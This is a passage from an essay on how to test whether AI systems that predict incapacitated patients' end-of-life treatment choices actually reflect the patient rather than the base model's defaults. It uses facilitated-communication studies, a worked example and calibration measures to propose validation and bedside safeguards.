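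Answers given beforehand can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma and colleagues in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable, but about 30 per cent changed theirs unpredictably. A system that accurately predicted the widow's preferences at 69 might have been wrong about them two years later.

### The precedent of facilitated communication

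Researchers faced a similar problem with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who cannot speak while that person points to letters on a keyboard. The method produced fluent sentences from people nobody had thought could read, and many families and teachers were convinced that the words were those people's own.

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993, *Mental Retardation*) tested whether users or their helpers were doing the writing, working with the 12 most competent users in an autism programme and nine of their helpers. They showed the user and the helper a picture each, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones, and asked the user to type what the picture showed. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the pictures the helpers had seen, which showed that the helpers had been deciding what to type without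 knowing it.

Defenders of the method replied that such tests make users anxious, and that failures in a few cases don't rule out success in others. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) tried to meet both objections in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*. They tested all 11 children who regularly used the method in the two schools of a Finnish city that had adopted it. A speech therapist the children knew ran the sessions and accepted approximate answers. Instead of using screens, helpers closed their eyes or sat where they could not see the material. The tests did not confirm the method for any of the children, although school staff had judged six of them to be of normal or superior intelligence based on what they had "written". Two children who could already write a little on their own did worse with a helper.

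Saloviita and colleagues also note that studies without such controls had always supported the method, while controlled tests of message passing had refuted it. A helper's sincerity, fluent text and a family's recognition were therefore no evidence of authorship. Researchers could establish who wrote a message only by giving the helper and the user different information.

A personal predictor could fail in the same way, with the base model in the helper's place. It might produce sentences the family recognises, while the decision comes from the base model's default values. The comparison is imperfect because a predictor may draw on both the person's data and the base model, so a test will usually show how much each contributed rather than identify a single source. But the same method applies, and the most informative questions are those on which the person's answer differs from what the model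 would say without her data.

### Forty dilemmas

Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher of 66, wants to know whether a personal predictor could represent her. She answers 40 yes-or-no treatment dilemmas before seeing any of the system's output, because agreement afterwards might show only that the system had persuaded her. Two weeks later she answers them again and gives the same answer to 34. The developer then compares her first answers with the system's predictions, with a population baseline (the usual answers of people like her), and with the predictions the system makes when given a stranger's file instead of hers.

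| | Matches with Ruth's first answers | Share of 40 | Relative to her own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, two weeks later | 34 | 85% | 100% |
| System with her file | 30 | 75% | 88% |
| Population baseline | 27 | 67.5% | 79% |
| System with a stranger's file | 26 | 65% | 76% |

Ruth's data account for only about four of the system's 30 matches, since it gets 26 when given somebody else's file. The developer could still truthfully advertise that the system reaches 88 per cent of Ruth's own consistency.

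Even the 88 per cent is slightly generous, because a system could score higher than 34. Ruth fails to repeat an answer if she slips on either occasion, but a prediction only has to match her first answer. If she has a settled view on every dilemma and is equally likely to slip on each, her slip rate is about 8 per cent, and a system that knew all her settled views would match about 37 of her first answers.

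Real systems have produced almost the same figures. A study of the digital twins that Peng and colleagues later tested found them 72 per cent accurate, which was 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The study did not compare them with twins built from demographic facts alone. Peng and colleagues made that comparison on new questions and found that the data beyond demographics did not significantly improve accuracy.

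Personal data can help much more than they helped Ruth. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports both comparisons. On a general survey of attitudes, people repeated 79.5 per cent of their answers after two weeks. Always giving the most common answer matched 59.3 per cent, demographic facts raised this only to 60.4, and a two-hour interview combined with survey answers raised it to 72.8, two-thirds of the way from the most common answer to people's own consistency. But the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions in games played for real money. A developer can't assume that a system that has learned someone's attitudes can also predict what she will do when money is at stake.

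Ruth's husband should also predict her answers to the 40 dilemmas, provided he did not help compile her file and has not seen the system's predictions. Which answers he gets wrong matters more than how many he gets right. A system that matches 30 of her answers is useful to him if it correctly predicts many of those he misses, but nearly useless if it misses the same ones.

The 13 dilemmas that the baseline gets wrong should be counted separately, because they are the equivalent of the different pictures. Suppose one system keeps all 27 of the baseline's matches and adds three of Ruth's 13 unusual answers, for a total of 30. Another system that matches eight of the 13 but loses five of the 27 also totals 30. The second system has captured more of what is distinctive about her, but it makes new mistakes on ordinary questions.

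Forty dilemmas are also too few to show much about how well the system predicts one person, beyond revealing a gross failure. Suppose the system's predictions with the two files differ on only four dilemmas, and the predictions made with Ruth's file are right all four times. A fair coin has a 1 in 16 chance of landing heads four times in a row, so even this result could easily be luck. Hundreds of dilemmas would give a firmer answer but would exhaust her. Developers can test hundreds of people instead, but that shows how well the system works on average rather than for Ruth.

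Averages across people can also hide errors about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, note that a set of predictions can match a population perfectly even when shuffled at random among its members. In the 12 studies they reconstructed, digital twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average. Any validation report for a medical predictor should therefore compare each prediction with the answer of the person it was about.

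The choice of questions can also inflate a score. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the base model had been trained on descriptions of the classic one. Published treatment scenarios may have the same problem, so testers should write new ones. They should also remove questions that the person's file already answers, as Park and colleagues did with survey items that overlapped with their interviews. Finding a recorded answer is useful, but it doesn't test prediction. *PRIME* (2025), a study of personalised language models, ran two small models on each question without any information about the user, to screen out questions that common sense could answer. Ruth's developer could do the same, since her answer to a dilemma that nearly everyone answers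 alike would reveal very little about her.

### Rewording the question and changing the labels

The next checks need no new answers from Ruth. Each involves changing something that should make little or no difference and seeing whether the prediction changes.

The first check is whether the wording of a question changes the model's answers. Sharadin, whom Earp and colleagues quote, warns that politeness and word choice in a prompt can substantially affect a model's performance. A tester could ask whether Ruth would accept a tracheostomy and, separately, whether she would refuse it. If the system gives a 60 per cent chance that she would accept and a 65 per cent chance that she would refuse, its answers are partly biased towards yes. Earp and colleagues suggest combining the answers to several versions of a prompt, which should reduce such effects. Consistent answers don't show that a model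 is accurate, however, because a program that predicts refusal for every patient would also pass this test.

Running Ruth's file through a different base model shows how much the prediction depends on which model the hospital bought. If one model gives a 72 per cent chance that she would refuse and another gives 45, her family should see both figures.

A tester can also change a demographic label, such as "widow" to "married woman", and compare the effect with that of reversing a relevant remark the person wrote. For the widow after her stroke, the tester could change "I would rather die than live like that" to "I could get used to living like that". If changing the label moves the estimate by 15 points and reversing the remark moves it by five, the system is relying more on her demographic group than on what she said. Even if changing the label has no effect, the system may still be stereotyping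 her, because it can infer the same facts from her name, her church and her turns of phrase.

### Giving the system a stranger's file

Swapping the person's file for someone else's is the closest counterpart to showing the helper and the user different pictures, but a careless swap changes the file's subject matter as well as its author. A random stranger might be a 25-year-old who writes about football. If the system does worse with his file, this may show only that a file about illness and old age is more useful than one about football, whoever wrote it.

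Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured the size of this problem on a task unrelated to medicine, in which a model sorted news articles into categories using articles from a user's history. The model was 79.4 per cent accurate with the user's own history. Accuracy fell by 10.1 points with a random user's history and by 3.6 with a similar user's. They then built artificial histories from other people's articles, matching the categories and approximate content of the original, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. This suggests that most of the benefit of a user's own history came from the subjects she read about rather than from anything more particular to her.

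The random history was worse than none. A model trained to work without any history was right 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for the model with a random user's history. Most of the 10.1-point drop therefore came from misleading information, and the user's own history added only 2.3 points. Ruth's four matches could also overstate what her data contribute. The stranger's file scored one below the population baseline, so it may have misled the system, and three might be a fairer estimate.

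A better swap would use the file of another woman of about Ruth's age who is also a retired teacher, has had a similar illness and writes about as much. If the system predicts Ruth equally well from that woman's file, it has learned about a type of person. The prediction can still be useful, but the hospital should then present it as a population estimate. The developer should also run the system with no file, preferably in a version designed to work without one.

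Developers also need to test a system on people who were not in its training data. Patients arriving at a hospital, for example, would usually be new to a system shared by many people. For such users, Romanova and colleagues found that a person's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from no advantage. The result depends on the task. In *PRIME*, replacing users' profiles with those of more and less similar people lowered every measure of performance. A good result is therefore possible, but developers can't infer one from the amount of personal data a system holds.

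### Tracing an answer or declining to give one

A file swap shows how much the file contributes overall. A family deciding about one treatment also needs to know which evidence a particular prediction depends on. If a system puts retrieved passages in the prompt, a tester can remove each one in turn and rerun the prediction. If the estimate stays at 72 per cent without the widow's email about the nursing home, the prediction did not depend on that email.

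Fine-tuned models are much harder to check. Marchegiani explains that tracing an output back to training text takes a great deal of computing, and that some methods work poorly when the model paraphrases. A developer could retrain the model without the email and compare the results, but a hospital can't do that for every passage while a patient waits. This is a strong practical reason to prefer systems that keep the evidence outside the model's weights.

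When tracing works, it can show that an email changed the prediction, but not whether the patient meant what she wrote or whether the email was a good reason for the change. Someone who knew her still has to judge both.

When a person's file contains nothing relevant to a choice, the system should report this and make no prediction. A tester can check this by deleting every passage about illness, dependence and death from the files of people whose answers are known. If the system still predicts their choices with the same confidence, it is presenting its default values as theirs.

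Declining to answer can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose Ruth's system answers only 25 of the 40 dilemmas and gets 21 right, or 84 per cent. If the population baseline also gets 21 of those 25, the system has skipped the questions on which people differ, and those are the ones her family would need help with. Developers should report how many questions a system answered and how the baseline did on the same questions.

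### Decoys

The remaining check is on the person's approval. Ruth might read each recommendation and say that it captures what she would want, but she might say this about anything well written. To find out, a researcher could show her ten of the system's real predictions mixed with ten decoys that recommend the opposite in equally polished prose. If she endorses nine of the real ones and six of the decoys, her 90 per cent approval is much weaker evidence that the system captures what she wants, because she also approved 60 per cent of the opposite recommendations.

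In the workshops described in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, participants sometimes endorsed the opposite of what they had just chosen, which came close to such a test by accident. Deliberately showing a person a text that contradicts her choice would be just as ambiguous, because she might endorse it out of politeness or because it made her reconsider. Asking her to answer the dilemma again a week later, without the text in front of her, would help to distinguish the two.

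Decoys involve some deception on a painful subject, so Ruth should agree in advance to see some false recommendations and learn afterwards which ones were false. None of them should go into her advance directive.

Relatives also can't certify a system just because it sounds like the person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that imitated one of its authors using ten years of personal messages. In each round, a friend or colleague chatted for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners, about subjects such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, and then guessed which was the author. In 20 rounds that paired the author with the system, the judges picked the author 13 times, which is not reliably better than guessing. In ten rounds that paired the system with a friend imitating the author, they picked the system seven times.

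With so few rounds, this doesn't show that such systems can generally pass for someone. But it does make a daughter's remark that "that's exactly how Mum talks" poor evidence that the system knows what her mother would decide about a ventilator. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning better captured a person's everyday chat style, while methods that looked up past messages did better on opinions and preferences. The system that sounds most like the widow may therefore not be the one that best predicts her choice. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a sensible precaution in which judges who don't know where a text came from rate its faithfulness to the task separately from its resemblance to the user's style. For a medical predictor, the patient would have to judge the predicted decision itself. Marchegiani adds that a system need not use the patient's voice at all.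 A sentence such as "please just let me go" in her familiar phrasing would distress her family and seem to come from her even if nothing in her file supported it.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a test of whether language models can judge the output of personalised research tools in place of the users, which could save developers time. Four models saw the same material as the users, along with examples, and predicted whether each user would like a given output. None did significantly better than always guessing the more common verdict.

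### What existing standards cover

Developers have no agreed way to check these models. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, whom Earp and colleagues quote, wrote that there was still no consensus on evaluation, and Earp and colleagues accept that validation remains a problem. Basu followed DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the early clinical evaluation of AI decision support. Such a guideline helps readers see what researchers did, but it does not set the accuracy a preference predictor must reach or the standard to compare it with.

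The most specific proposals from 2025 and 2026 come from research on simulated survey respondents. Peng and colleagues turn each of the five distortions they found in digital twins into a benchmark. For instance, twins' answers should vary as much as people's do, and each twin should be closer to its own person than to a twin built from demographic facts. Wang and colleagues note that a correction learned from one population may not work in another, which matters to hospitals that buy systems tested elsewhere.

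These benchmarks would catch many of the failures above, and a hospital could reasonably require them before buying a system. But they were designed for research, where a wrong answer about one participant does little harm. They don't cover decoys, refusals to answer, or what a family can do when it thinks the system is wrong.

### At the bedside

Before anyone opens the prediction, staff should record what the patient is doing now. Earp and colleagues note that this behavior may also give clues to earlier wishes. Without this step, staff may trust the prediction over the patient's behavior. Four of the Finnish children sometimes resisted facilitation by force or by spitting and kicking, but adults went on reading the typed sentences as the children's voice. A patient who keeps pulling off a breathing mask may be refusing treatment, or the mask may hurt. Staff should adjust it, treat any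 pain and try again before deciding what the gesture means.

The output should include a tested measure of uncertainty. If a system gives many patients a 72 per cent chance of refusing a treatment, about 72 in 100 of them should refuse. But a system can meet this condition without distinguishing between individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 people would refuse. A system that gives everybody a 70 per cent chance of refusing meets the condition. A second system gives 90 per cent to 50 people, of whom 45 would refuse, and 50 per cent to the other 50, of whom 25 would. Its probabilities are also accurate, and they show which people are more likely to refuse.

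The Brier score, which Park and colleagues used for 200 of their participants, shows the difference between the two systems. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the person refuses and 0 if not, so lower is better. The first system scores 0.21 and the second 0.17. The widow's children need to know, rather than the formula, the estimates with and without their mother's data and how often the system has been right about people who gave unusual answers.

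They also need a way to challenge it. A daughter who objects should be able to see which passages the system used, dispute one, add a letter it never had, and get an answer from a named person before the doctors do anything irreversible. Participants in the Singapore workshops imagined a similar arrangement, in which a system could speak for the patient but a human had to sign off. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* also calls for clear accountability and for rules about when to cut an agent off. The hospital should count how often signers depart from the prediction, because if they never do in several hundred cases, the signature has become a formality and the system is making the decisions.

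If a patient recovers capacity, someone should ask her what she would have wanted, and only then show her what the system predicted. They should ask separately what she wants from now on, because the illness may have changed her mind. If she agrees, they should put that second answer in a new directive. Over time, the hospital can compare patients' answers to the first question with the stored predictions.

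This record will miss patients who wanted treatment and died because the system predicted that they would refuse it, so a hospital that follows its predictor closely could go for years without hearing a complaint about its worst mistakes. Only tests on people who can still answer would show how often the system makes these mistakes. The record can reveal the opposite error, in which patients received treatment they would have refused, although some of those patients will have come to be glad of it.
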